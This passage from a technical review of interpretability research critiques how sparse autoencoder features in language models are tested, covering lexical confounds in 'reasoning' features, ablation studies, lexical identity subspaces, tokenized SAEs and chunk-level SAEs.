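In that setting, putting tokens at the beginning was the most effective method for 70% of the features. The text that follows cannot affect the activations at those tokens, so if the feature responds there, the tokens are sufficient. But the beginning of a text is an unusual place, and some features respond to position. Inserting three random tokens would show how much of the effect comes from simply disturbing the text, but Ma and colleagues report no such control.

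Inserted words can also change the meaning. Adding "therefore" between "The road was icy" and "The bus was late" turns two observations into an inference, and a true reasoning feature should activate on it. This probably affects only a minority of cases, since most random insertions produce nonsense rather than an argument, but the test counts every such case as evidence against the feature.

### Counterexamples written by a language model

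Ma and colleagues then used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to examine the context-dependent features, up to 20 per setting. They gave it each feature's top tokens and some reasoning texts with the activation at each token, and it proposed an explanation of what the feature responds to. To test the explanation, it wrote non-reasoning texts that fit the pattern and paraphrases of the feature's strongest reasoning examples that avoided the pattern.

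A text without reasoning counted as a valid counterexample if the feature's activation exceeded half of its maximum on the reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round until it had three valid counterexamples of each kind, for at most ten rounds. It then judged the feature based on all the evidence.

Gemini evaluated 248 features from the 14 main settings and classified none as genuine reasoning features. It classified 236 of them as confounds with high confidence. It also classified none of the 126 features from the other eight settings as genuine.

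Most searches for counterexamples were short, which matters because three counterexamples would prove little if they were rare finds among hundreds of attempts. Ma and colleagues give the number of rounds for 153 features, without explaining why the number is not 248. Three quarters of these searches ended within two rounds, so at least three of at most ten attempts of each kind succeeded. These features are therefore easy to activate with text that contains no reasoning, and reasoning that doesn't activate them is easy to produce.

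#### Feature 4010

Feature 4010 of Gemma 3 4B, at layer 22, illustrates the procedure. It was among the 100 features that best separated General Inquiry texts from ordinary ones. Its strongest examples are children's arithmetic problems about marbles, cookies and stamps, so a reader might well think the feature is for planning a calculation.

The feature stayed in the context-dependent class after injection, so none of the eight methods had a clear effect. Gemini then described the feature as a detector for the phrase "First, I need to", active at the word "I". Gemini's first set of counterexamples includes "First, I need to wipe the table" and "First, I need to unlock the front door". According to Gemini, the feature was as active on these sentences as on the arithmetic, at about 677. If 677 is also the feature's maximum on the reasoning texts, the two thresholds were about 339 and 34.

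To test the other direction, Gemini rewrote the marble problem so that it began "Start by noting the 7 marbles Olivia has originally". The paraphrase still adds 7 and 2 to get 9, but the feature's activation fell below the lower threshold. The feature was judged a confound with high confidence.

The verdict seems right, but the three counterexamples are weaker evidence than they look. They all begin with the same words, and when the model processes "I", it has not yet read "need to" or anything about a table. The activation at "I" must therefore be the same in all three, and in any arithmetic text that begins this way, so they amount to a single counterexample. They also cannot show whether the feature responds to the phrase itself or to the expectation that a plan will follow. To find out, one could put the phrase after a maths problem in one text and after a remark about a dirty kitchen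 in another, so that the model has different information by the time it reaches "I". The description is also too specific, because at "I" the feature should respond equally to "First, I fell off the ladder".

Injection surprisingly missed a feature for such a short phrase, possibly because of the phrase's position. All three counterexamples begin with the phrase, whereas Ma and colleagues inserted short sequences at random positions and put only single tokens at the beginning. Gemini also explained other features in the context-dependent class by vocabulary alone, such as one for words like "birds", "eggs" and "interface". "Context-dependent" therefore means only that these insertions had little effect, and the injection test can miss lexical features as well as exaggerate their number.

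#### Are the counterexamples free of reasoning?

For another feature, one text that is supposed to contain no reasoning begins "First, I need to determine if the car tires are properly inflated". The speaker then looks up the recommended pressure and works out which tyre is low. This looks like an everyday case of "deliberative planning", which Ma and colleagues counted as reasoning in the first version of their paper. Other counterexamples are better. For example, one feature activated on a text in which someone promises to come over after work and perhaps bring ice.

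The paraphrases are usually convincing as reasoning, but a feature could be inactive on them for more than one reason. It could represent one form of reasoning, such as choosing the next step, and be inactive on a text that only carries out a sum. Feature absorption could also make it inactive. Either explanation would count against labeling the feature "reasoning" without showing that it responds only to words.

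### Would a genuine feature pass?

A test that nothing passes may be too strict. To find out, a researcher needs a positive control, which is a feature that should pass and that goes through the same steps. Ma and colleagues report none, so we don't know whether any SAE feature for any concept would pass their test.

It might not, because features become less specific at low activations, and a persistent search will find odd cases for almost any of them. Gemini also proposed the explanation, wrote the counterexamples and judged the results, and the paper gives no fixed score above which a feature counts as genuine.

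The lack of a control also limits what one can conclude from finding no genuine features among the 248. If the procedure always detected a genuine feature, and the 248 were a random sample, one could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1.2% of such features are genuine. If it detected only one in ten, the limit would be about 12%.

A suitable control could be a feature that has already survived changes of wording and represents something easier to define than reasoning, such as errors in computer code. The researchers would select it by contrast, inject its top tokens, and have Gemini look for counterexamples. Features for cooking or football would also help as negative controls. If 80% of them also count as token-driven, the high figures for reasoning reflect SAE features in general more than anything specific to reasoning.

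Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by contrast. They note that a feature might mix a verbal cue with some aspect of reasoning, and that information about reasoning might be spread over many features or stored in a nonlinear form. They test one feature at a time and would miss all of this. Even so, their results are a serious problem for the usual method, because a large $d$ between reasoning texts and ordinary ones is clearly not enough to call a feature a reasoning feature.

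#### The steering test

Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 12B with its three top-ranked features at layer 22. They added each feature's direction at twice its maximum activation and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, and GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

| Steered feature | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
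| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

They summarise this as "minimal changes or degradations". The change for feature 578 is small, but the fall from 37.9% to 13.6% on GPQA is a loss of almost two thirds of the correct answers. Guessing on four-option questions would give 25%, so the steered model probably often failed to produce a usable answer.

This result is weak evidence about reasoning. Steering strongly in almost any direction can disrupt a model, and the test included neither a random direction for comparison nor a weaker setting. Ma and colleagues themselves warn that steering does not reliably show what a feature encodes. An improvement would also have been ambiguous, because earlier work raised scores on such problems just by making a model write "wait" instead of stopping.

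### Features that survive a change of words

Other SAE features have passed at least some tests of this kind. The best-known examples come from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. To test it, they gave the model the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Russian, Greek, Korean and Vietnamese, after removing any English in brackets. The feature had the highest average activation of any feature in every language. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text.

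The translations rule out a feature that responds only to the English words. The Russian and Greek sentences share no letters with "Golden Gate Bridge", although the Vietnamese one still contains "San Francisco". The feature could still respond to the bridge's name in many languages, because every translation includes the name, but the pictures make that much less likely. A feature for a broader subject, such as San Francisco, would also explain both results, but this feature's strongest activations were nearly all references to the bridge, and other landmarks in the city activated it only weakly.

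The tests of a feature for errors in code went in both directions. Templeton and colleagues first saw it respond to a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a Python program, and then eliminated simpler explanations one by one:

- It responded to similar mistakes in the languages C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python.
- It did not respond to misspellings in English prose, so it was not a general detector of typos.
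- It responded to division by zero and to invalid inputs, so it was not limited to typos in code.

Some of the strongest examples for the code error feature contain words like "Crashes" and "undefined", so vocabulary may still contribute. But vocabulary can't explain why the feature responds to the misspelling "rihgt" or to a division by zero. Templeton and colleagues don't claim that the feature covers all errors in code, and they suspect that many other features represent particular kinds of error.

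A third feature resembles the "bank" problem even more closely. It was active on the function name "bar" when the program defined "bar" as adding two numbers, but not when it defined "bar" as multiplying them. It was also active when "bar" called another function that did the adding. The name is the same each time, so word form cannot explain the difference. A plus sign earlier in the program might explain it, since attention could carry information about the sign to the name. A definition that adds without a plus sign, such as `sum([a, b])` in Python, would test whether the feature responds to addition or to the plus sign.

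These examples show that features beyond single words exist, but not how common they are. Templeton and colleagues chose the bridge feature partly because it was easy to interpret. They also found it hard to measure how reliably a feature responds to text that fits its description, because such text is difficult to produce without bias. Their examples are also compatible with the results on reasoning. A dictionary could have a feature for a bridge, which is a single named object, and none for reasoning, which covers many different activities.

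#### SAEs that never saw the class word

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a separate SAE on the output of each attention head, using only texts that express a class without naming it. For classes of animals, the texts consisted of species names, so the training data included species of bird, for example, but not the word "bird".

They then compared the 32 features most active at the class word with the 32 features most often active across the examples. The two lists shared 15 features for mammals, 22 for birds, 23 for fish and 25 for reptiles.

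The SAE cannot have formed these features around the class word, because the word was not in its training data. The features may still be lexical in a wider sense, because the names of birds are words that often occur near "bird". It is also unclear from the description of the data whether names that contain a class word, such as "blackbird" or "catfish", were left out.

The overlap also lacks a baseline, because Saurez and colleagues don't report how many features the word shares with examples of the wrong class. Some of the shared features may respond to any animal, or to any short text. If the word "bird" also shares 20 of its 32 features with the examples of fish, only about two of the 22 it shares with the examples of birds are specific to birds.

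Their classification results fill part of this gap. They assigned each example to the class whose word had the most similar SAE activations. With the best attention head in Llama-3-8B, this method classified 92% of the animals correctly, while random guessing among the six classes would get about 17%. The features of that head must therefore distinguish between classes. In GPT-2 small, the best head reached only 27%.

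They also tested an ambiguous word, "Apple". Texts about the fruit and texts about the company both had activations similar to those for "Apple" alone, and classification was about as accurate with this one label (69%) as with separate labels for the two meanings (66%). But their one published example of a fruit text contains the word "fruit". If the others do too, that word alone would be enough to tell the two meanings apart.

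### A test set for a "finance" feature

Suppose someone has labelled a feature "finance" because it is active in "She opened a savings account at the bank". There are at least three narrower explanations. The feature could respond to the word "bank" in any sense, to any of a long list of English words associated with finance, or to "bank" only when it means a lender. The texts below distinguish between these three explanations and the original label. "Yes" means the feature should be active somewhere in the text.

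| Test | Text | Word "bank" | Finance words | "Bank" as lender | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | She opened a savings account at the bank. | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Same word, other meaning | The otter left the river and climbed the bank. | yes | yes | no | no |
| Other finance words, other meanings | The soup needs more stock and the glue needs time to bond. | no | yes | no | no |
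| Synonym | The lender turned down her mortgage. | no | yes | no | yes |
| Translation | Άνοιξε λογαριασμό στην τράπεζα. | no | no | no | yes |
| Paraphrase | She gave him ten thousand in May, and he has to give her eleven thousand back next May. | no | no | no | yes |
| Bare word | bank | yes | yes | unclear | unclear |
| Unrelated | It snowed all night in the mountains. | no | no | no | no |

The Greek sentence means "She opened an account at the bank". German would be a poor choice because its word for a bank is also "Bank". In the second and third texts, the clue comes before the ambiguous word so the model can use it: the river before "bank", the soup before "stock", the glue before "bond".

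Testing the bare word is informative only if the feature is inactive. A feature for the written word should be active on it, so an inactive feature needs some context. If the feature is active, the model may just be treating a lone "bank" as a lender, the more common meaning. The unrelated text checks for features that are active on a large share of all inputs, like the GPT-2 feature that was sense-blind for 232 words.

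Real features may not match any column exactly. A feature that responds to the translation but not to the paraphrase may respond to financial vocabulary in several languages. One that responds to everything in the last column except the synonym may be inactive on "mortgage" because a feature for that word fires instead. The probe test for absorption could confirm this.

One sentence per row can illustrate the predictions but not test them. A researcher could use 20 sentences per row, fix a threshold in advance, and report how often the feature is active in each row instead of stopping after three counterexamples. If it were active in 18 of 20 paraphrases, the true rate would probably be between 70 and 97%. Whoever writes the sentences should not see the activations first, and someone should check the paraphrases for financial words, which a person or model asked to write about finance will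 tend to use.

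## Ablation, correction and retraining

Changing the text shows what activates a feature, but not whether the model uses it. Researchers test this by intervening in the activations. In an ablation, they set a neuron or feature to zero or to its average and see how the output changes. The output may depend heavily on a feature that responds only to the form of a word, and not at all on one with an accurate label.

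Grammatical number provides examples of both. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) studied how Pythia-70M, a very small model, predicts "is" or "are" after a phrase like "The men in the park". They trained SAEs on its attention and MLP outputs and looked for features whose activations barely overlapped between the singular and plural versions of a prompt. They then replaced each candidate feature's activation with its activation from the other version and measured how this affected the model's choice between singular and plural across 367 pairs of verb forms.

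One such feature, number 134 in the first MLP layer, is active on plural nouns. Lowering its activation on "dogs" to its value for "dog" made singular verbs more likely. Raising it on "dog" made plural verbs more likely, but by less. The model therefore uses this feature of the noun's form to choose the correct verb. But Solinsky and Pakhomov also found that some features active on plural nouns have no effect on the verb. A search that only compared plural nouns with singular ones could not have distinguished these features from the ones that affect the verb.

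An effect on the output, including one found by steering, is not enough to show that the model uses a feature either. Setting feature 961 in the fifth MLP layer to a high value at the end of a prompt reliably made plural verbs more likely. But in "The dogs that the cat sees", the next verb has to agree with "dogs", while the feature's normal activation follows the number of "cat". The model therefore does not use the feature for this kind of agreement, even though the feature can change the verb.

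### Ablating neurons that distinguish meanings

Ait Hou and Hwa used ablation to test their division of GPT-2's neurons into sense-selective and sense-blind ones. For each of 53 words, they replaced the activations of 142 neurons at the word with each neuron's average, in all layers at once. They then measured the change in perplexity on sentences with each of the word's two meanings. Perplexity is higher when the model predicts a text less well. Their specificity score is the absolute difference between the two changes.

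| Ablated neurons | Selective for the first meaning | Selective for the second meaning | Sense-blind | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change on first-meaning sentences | +0.55 | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.64 |
| Change on second-meaning sentences | −0.10 | +2.62 | +0.17 | −0.32 |
| Specificity | 0.66 | 2.52 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Ait Hou and Hwa report that ablating selective neurons is 6.6 times as specific as ablating sense-blind ones. This figure is the average for the two selective groups (0.66 and 2.52) divided by the value for the sense-blind neurons (0.24). Separately, the selective groups are 2.75 and 10.5 times as specific, so most of the advantage comes from the second meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa do not explain this difference.

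The result for the first meaning is weak. Ablating neurons selected for that meaning changed the perplexity of those sentences by 0.55, while ablating random neurons changed it by 0.64 in the opposite direction. The table has no error bars, so the change of 0.55 could easily be noise, though an increase of 2.62 is less likely to be.

A ratio can be large even when the effect is small, if its denominator is close to zero. For the word "match", ablating sense-blind neurons in one layer had a specificity of 0.010. Ablating selective neurons was 5.5 times as specific, but that is only about 0.055, a very small difference in perplexity.

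In larger models, the advantage of selective neurons nearly disappears. Ait Hou and Hwa also measured how much each ablation changed the model's whole distribution over next tokens. In models with up to 345 million parameters, the change was three to five times as large for selective neurons as for the other groups, but only 1.2 to 2.1 times as large in models with 12 to 13 billion.

Low specificity can mean that an ablation harms both meanings equally or harms neither. Ait Hou and Hwa describe the effect of sense-blind neurons as collateral damage, which suggests equal harm, but their averages of −0.07 and +0.17 show hardly any harm. Sense-blind neurons may still matter for tasks that depend on the word itself. For example, one could test whether the ablated model can still repeat "bank" correctly later in the text.

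### Disambiguation and fact editing

If shared-word neurons hurt performance, leaving them out should improve practical results. In the earlier test on 20 nouns, using only the most selective quarter of GPT-2's neurons improved results by 1.5 percentage points over using all of them, eliminating about one error in eight. Ait Hou and Hwa emphasise the 6.2-point gap between the selective neurons and the sense-blind ones, but that gap doesn't measure the benefit of filtering, because nobody would use the sense-blind neurons alone.

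Even this improvement may have little to do with word identity. A classifier with thousands of inputs and limited training data often does better with fewer, well-chosen inputs, whatever the discarded ones represent. Comparing the selective quarter with a quarter chosen by another criterion would help separate the two explanations.

Fact editing offers a more direct reason to avoid shared neurons. ROME, a method for changing a fact in a trained model, adds a small correction to the MLP's second matrix so that one pattern of neuron activations leads to a new output. In a simplified version, a correction made for activations $k$ changes the output for other activations $k'$ by the fraction

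$$\frac{k \cdot k'}{k \cdot k}$$

of the intended change. Take the earlier example of three neurons with activations (3, 4, 0) in the loan sentence and (3, 0, 4) in the river sentence. An edit made for the loan sentence changes the output for the river sentence by 9/25, or 36%, of the intended amount. If the edit uses only the second neuron, it has no effect on the river sentence. If it uses only the first neuron, which is active in both, it affects both sentences equally.

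Ait Hou and Hwa found the same order in GPT-2, but with much smaller differences. Edits restricted to sense-selective neurons had a selectivity of 0.540, standard edits 0.519, and edits restricted to sense-blind neurons 0.512. Filtering therefore gained 0.021 over standard edits. This gain is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002), but the p-value does not measure whether it is large enough to matter. The largest gain at any layer was 0.046.

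The paper does not define the scale of this score. If the score is the intended meaning's share of the total change, the three edits in the example would score 1, 0.74 and 0.5. A score of 0.540 would then mean that a filtered edit still changes the other meaning about 85% as much as the intended one, so sense-selective neurons would separate the two meanings far less cleanly than the example assumes.

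### The lexical identity subspace

Researchers can remove certain directions from the activations instead of leaving out whole neurons. Ait Hou and Hwa took 62 words with suitable synonyms and subtracted each synonym's average activation from that of the original word. For "bank" and "lender", the shared meaning should largely cancel, leaving what is specific to the word "bank". But if the average for "bank" includes sentences about rivers, some of the riverside meaning will also remain.

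They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the 62 differences vary most. They call the space spanned by the top directions the lexical identity subspace. If the columns of $U$ are these directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others, removing them from an activation vector $x$ gives

$$x' = x - UU^{\top}x$$

The next table shows how the similarity of sentence pairs, averaged over layers, changes. The gap is the similarity of word-only pairs minus that of meaning-only pairs, which is the numerator of the lexical contribution ratio.

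| Directions removed | GPT-2: gap | GPT-2: $R_{lex}$ | Pythia-1B: gap | Pythia-1B: $R_{lex}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.65 | 0.097 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.087 | 0.52 | 0.062 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.047 | 0.41 | 0.033 | 0.29 |
| 50 | −0.028 | below 0 | −0.032 | below 0 |

Twenty directions are less than 1% of the dimensions in either model, so a small part of the space accounts for much of the word's effect.

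#### Two errors in the published results

According to the version of the paper available in April 2026, removing 20 directions reduces the gap by 37 to 51%, but those percentages are the reduction in $R_{lex}$. The gap itself shrinks by 61% in GPT-2 and 66% in Pythia-1B. $R_{lex}$ falls less because it is a ratio whose denominator, the full range of overlap, also shrinks.

The correct figures are better for the method. If we again assume that the contributions of word and meaning add, and treat the layer averages as single values, we can calculate both contributions from the gap and the ratio. In GPT-2, removing 20 directions lowers the word's contribution from about 0.15 to 0.08 and leaves the meaning's at about 0.03. In Pythia-1B, the word's contribution falls from 0.13 to 0.07, while the meaning's stays between 0.03 and 0.04. The projection removes nearly half of the word's contribution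 in both models without visibly reducing the meaning's.

The other error is in the changes in similarity listed for each kind of pair, which appear to have the wrong sign. With 20 directions removed from GPT-2, the paper lists a rise of 0.019 in word-only similarity and a fall of 0.054 in meaning-only similarity, which would widen the gap from 0.119 to 0.192. With both signs reversed, the gap becomes 0.046, which matches the reported 0.047 apart from rounding. Reversing the signs reproduces the reported gap in five of the six rows.

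The reversed signs also make more sense geometrically, because removing the directions that separate words from their synonyms should make the synonyms more similar. Ait Hou and Hwa explain the supposed fall in synonym similarity by saying that models partly encode shared meaning along word-form directions. If their signs are wrong, synonym similarity did not fall and this explanation is unnecessary.

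#### What the projection leaves open

The reversal at 50 directions is less surprising given that the 62 difference vectors span at most 62 dimensions. Removing 50 takes away almost everything that separated these words' averages from those of their synonyms. Nothing in the paper indicates that the comparison used other words. A better test would find the directions using half of the words and measure the gap on the other half.

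Ait Hou and Hwa removed the directions from recorded activations before comparing them, not from the model while it was running. Their results therefore show that removing the directions can correct a similarity measure, but not whether the model could still predict text without them. The model may well depend on these directions, since it has to keep track of the words in its input.

### Adjusting the polysemanticity score

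Ait Hou and Hwa also propose a correction for the standard scores that count how many unrelated things a neuron responds to. If $P_j$ is the score of neuron $j$, the adjusted score is

$$P_j^{adj} = P_j - R_{lex}\,\bar{P}\,F_j$$

where $R_{lex}$ and the average score $\bar{P}$ are those of the neuron's layer, and $F_j$ is 1 for a form detector and 0 for any other neuron. In layer 6 of GPT-2, where the ratio is 0.423, an average score of 0.5 would lower each form detector's score by 0.21.

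The correction reclassifies 6.5% of the neurons flagged as polysemantic in layer 6, and 10.4% averaged over all layers. Ait Hou and Hwa call this a conservative lower bound because they count only the top 50 form detectors for each word. But about nine in ten flagged neurons remain classified as polysemantic, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that a substantial portion of measured polysemanticity is lexical identity.

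The formula is crude because it subtracts the same amount from every form detector in a layer. A neuron that responds reliably to "bank" may also respond to Korean text, and the correction could wrongly stop counting it as polysemantic. Of the reclassified neurons, 93 to 94% are sense-blind, meaning they respond alike to a word's two meanings, but this doesn't rule out responses to unrelated text.

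Calculating $R_{lex}$ also requires sentences with labelled meanings, which most text lacks, so for now the adjusted score is of little use outside controlled experiments. Ait Hou and Hwa tried to find the lexical identity subspace without labels by using the nearest words in GPT-2's embeddings in place of the synonyms. The resulting subspace overlapped with the original seven to ten times as much as a random one would, but the overlap was only 0.19 to 0.25.

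### Removing single-token features

Cho and colleagues ablated SAE features instead of neurons, choosing features whose direction is unusually close to the embedding of one token. Wherever such a feature was active, they subtracted its activation $f$ times its direction $w$ from the residual stream. They let the rest of the model run and measured the change in the token's logit, the score from which the model calculates the token's probability of coming next.

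This experiment covered 208 layers in seven combinations of model and SAE. In 178 of those layers, removing single-token features lowered the token's logit significantly more than removing other features with similar activations.

The effects are often small. For content nouns, the largest category, the logit dropped by 0.063 on average, and 87% of the features changed it by 0.1 or less. A drop of 0.1 reduces the token's odds by about 10%. For number features, the average drop was 0.522, which reduces the odds by about 41%.

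#### What the logit measures

The logits at a given position are for the next token. If a feature is active at "bank", the experiment therefore tests whether removing it makes the model less likely to write "bank" again next. This is an odd test for a feature that represents the current word, and it would be more natural to measure the effect on words that often follow "bank", such as "account". For example, Cunningham and colleagues found that removing their apostrophe feature mainly affected the prediction of the "s" that comes next.

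Part of the effect may also come from how Cho and colleagues chose the features. GPT-2 and the Gemma models use the same vectors to embed tokens and to compute logits. Near the end of such a model, subtracting a direction close to the embedding of "bank" therefore lowers the logit of "bank" almost automatically. To account for this, the researchers compared single-token features with other features that were equally close to an embedding. The difference remained significant in eight of nine cases, so closeness to the embedding does not fully explain the effect.

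#### Early and late layers

In Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope SAEs, removing a feature lowered the logit by 0.020 on average in the first quarter of the layers and by 0.262 in the last quarter. With another set of SAEs for the same model, the figures were 0.006 and 0.182. Cho and colleagues conclude that late features affect the output directly, while removing early ones lowers the logit by disrupting later layers.

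The features may also differ by layer. In early layers, a feature close to the embedding of "bank" probably indicates that the current token is "bank". Near the end of the model, such a feature could be promoting "bank" as the next token, in which case removing it would have a larger effect on that token's logit.

They measured the disruption of later layers with the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to the residual stream at an intermediate layer to see which tokens score highest there. Early ablations caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption as late ones. If the total is a sum over all later layers, much of that difference arises because more layers follow an early ablation. In a model with 26 layers, a layer in the first quarter has about 22 layers after it and one in the last quarter has about three, which alone gives a factor of about seven.

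#### Does the token recover?

Cho and colleagues report that the token recovers its rank in 96 to 98% of cases for Llama Scope SAEs, compared with 62 to 71% for Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma 2. They conclude that Llama Scope features are redundant, because other features make up for the missing one.

"Recovery" is a misleading term here. The researchers applied the logit lens at the same layer as the ablation and counted a token as recovered if its rank was still within twice its earlier value. No later layer could have compensated by that point, so a high recovery rate means that the ablation didn't change the rank much. The ablation can still affect the output: in Llama-3.1-8B, the recovery rate was 97.7%, but about 70% of the ablations changed the token's final logit by more than 0.1.

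The difference between the SAE families may also come from the language models. Cho and colleagues tested Llama Scope SAEs only on Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model based on it, and Gemma Scope SAEs only on Gemma models. Llama-3.1-8B uses separate vectors for embeddings and logits, so a direction close to a token's embedding need not much affect the token's rank under the logit lens. To attribute the gap to the SAEs, one would have to train both kinds of SAE on the same model.

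### Giving every token its own vector

If SAEs devote many features to recurring tokens, one remedy is to reconstruct the tokens in another way. *Tokenized SAEs* adds a table with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. The encoder stays the same, but the reconstruction becomes

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec} + W_{lookup}(t)$$

where $t$ is the current token. Each vector starts as the activation the model produces when it reads that token alone, and training then adjusts it. Because the table already supplies what "bank" usually contributes, the features are free to represent how this particular "bank" differs from the usual one.

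At layer 8 of GPT-2, tokenized SAEs matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active features. Across layers 5 to 11, they reached the final quality of the ordinary SAEs in a sixth to a tenth of the training time. Replacing activations in Pythia-1.4B with their reconstructions increased the model's text-prediction loss by 7.6% with ordinary SAEs and 4.5% with tokenized ones at layer 12, and by 15.5% and 12.1% at layer 20. These SAEs had little training, so the figures are preliminary.

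Fewer than 5% of the features in the tokenized SAEs responded strongly to any token on its own. In a blind rating of 20 features per SAE, on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), the average for TopK SAEs rose from 1.7 to 3.0. This increase is promising but weak evidence, because the sample was small and the scale was subjective.

For GPT-2, the table has about 38 million entries, twice as many as the encoder and decoder combined in each of the experiment's 12,288-feature SAEs. However, looking up a vector adds almost nothing to the computation.

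#### Where the token's information goes

The lookup vector can contain more than the token's identity. Suppose the activation at "bank" is $w + f$ in a loan sentence and $w + r$ in a river sentence, where $w$ stands for the word, $f$ for finance and $r$ for riversides. If the model treats a lone "bank" mostly as a lender, the lookup vector might be $w + 0.8f$. The features must then supply only $0.2f$ in the loan sentence, but $r - 0.8f$ in the river sentence.

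In the loan sentence, the finance feature needs an activation of only 0.2, and a strict sparsity limit may switch it off. A researcher who looks only at the features could conclude that the SAE has missed the financial meaning. As with feature absorption, the information is still in the reconstruction but in an unexpected place. In the river sentence, a feature has to remove the financial meaning as well as add the riverside one, so its direction depends on a default specific to the word "bank".

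The model uses much of the information such a table would hold. "Dogs" is plural in every sentence, so its lookup vector can supply the plural direction, and the SAE doesn't need a feature like the one that controls the verb in Pythia-70M. Ablating all the features of a tokenized SAE at "dogs" while keeping the lookup vector might leave the verb plural. Discarding the lookup vector as uninteresting could lose the information that determines the verb.

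The loss figures for Pythia-1.4B do not separate the contributions of the lookup vectors and the features, because the reconstructions contain both. One could replace the lookup vector for "dogs" with the one for "dog", leave the features unchanged, and see whether the model switches to singular verbs. Repeating the test with the features swapped and the lookup vector unchanged would show how much each part contributes.

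### Features for passages instead of tokens

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) average the activations over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens and give the SAE only the average. If "bank" occurs once in a chunk of 128 tokens, its vector contributes 1/128 of the average, while a direction present at every token keeps its full strength.

They trained three versions of the SAE on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Mean-Chunk reconstructs the average it receives. Cross-Chunk uses that average to predict the average of a neighbouring chunk from the same document, which the model has processed separately. Joint-Chunk does both. The comparison SAEs, BatchTopK and Temporal, reconstruct individual tokens, and Temporal also encourages neighbouring tokens to have similar features. Every SAE had 65,536 features and trained on the same billion tokens.

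Predicting a neighbouring chunk rewards information that the two chunks share, such as their topic. But documents also repeat words, so if one passage contains "mortgage", the next is more likely to contain it too. Keeping track of words therefore also helps Cross-Chunk somewhat.

#### Features without a surface rule

To count meaningful features, Wang and colleagues sampled 1,000 from each SAE and showed a language model ten passages that strongly activate each one. A feature passed if at least six passages shared a concept and no surface rule, such as an exact token or a fixed phrase, could explain the pattern by itself. Mean-Chunk had 348 passing features and BatchTopK had 172. Sampling error is about three percentage points for Mean-Chunk and slightly less for BatchTopK, much too small to explain the difference in pass rates.

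However, the measure suits chunk-level SAEs better, because the judge apparently sees whole passages without being shown where the feature was active. A token-level feature for errors in code may respond to one misspelled variable in a long program, and the judge could easily miss what the ten programs have in common. A feature for the overall topic is much easier to recognise.

The definition of a surface rule is also debatable. It includes named entities, so the Golden Gate Bridge feature of Claude 3 Sonnet might fail, even though it responds to translations and pictures. But a feature that responds to any word from a long list of financial terms could pass, because no single rule about word forms would describe it.

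#### Reasoning without the usual words

Wang and colleagues also tested whether features detect five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking (revising a plan after an obstacle). For each kind, they chose one feature per SAE and set a threshold that at most 5% of ordinary documents exceeded. They then had a language model rewrite 100 test passages in two ways, one keeping the reasoning without its typical words and the other keeping the words without the reasoning.

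With the typical words removed, the Mean-Chunk feature for backtracking still detected 66% of the passages, while the BatchTopK and Temporal features each detected fewer than 5%. The Mean-Chunk feature did much better than the features Ma and colleagues studied would suggest, although it still missed a third of the passages.

The test disadvantaged the token-level SAEs, because the removed words included some that had activated their features. Wang and colleagues did not choose words this way for Mean-Chunk. A fairer test would find the words that contribute most to each SAE's feature and remove all of them.

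How a document is scored also matters. A token-level feature counted as active if it exceeded the threshold at any token. When the researchers averaged BatchTopK's activations over chunks and set a new threshold, its backtracking feature correctly stayed inactive 24 percentage points more often on passages that had the words but no reasoning, but it detected the original reasoning passages 31 points less often. Some of the difference between the SAEs therefore comes from averaging, which researchers can also do with ordinary features after training.

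Other comparisons suggest that predicting the neighbour adds something that averaging does not. One used an SAE's features to find a passage from the same document among 749 candidates, with little overlap in wording. The right passage was in Cross-Chunk's top five in 77.0% of cases, compared with 64.1% for Temporal, though an advantage is expected because Cross-Chunk was trained on a similar task. Another comparison tested whether scientific papers with similar features belong to the same field. Cross-Chunk reached 70.6%, while Mean-Chunk, at 66.6%, was no better than averaged BatchTopK features, at 66.7%.

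#### What averaging discards

Mean-Chunk reaches 93.8% of perfect reconstruction by the paper's measure, but it reconstructs each chunk's average, which omits the differences between tokens. If a direction has a value of 1 at half of a chunk's tokens and −1 at the other half, its average is zero, and no SAE trained on averages can recover it.

This makes chunk-level SAEs poorly suited to tracing how a model chooses its next word. After "The dogs that the cat sees", the next verb must agree with the plural "dogs", but an average over the passage mixes "dogs" with the singular "cat". That loss hardly matters for identifying a document's topic. Wang and colleagues also found that Mean-Chunk's directions steered generated text towards the labelled concepts better than those of the other SAEs, so a direction learned from averages can still influence individual tokens. Finding out whether the model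 itself uses the direction would require removing it during normal operation, as with feature 961 in Pythia-70M.
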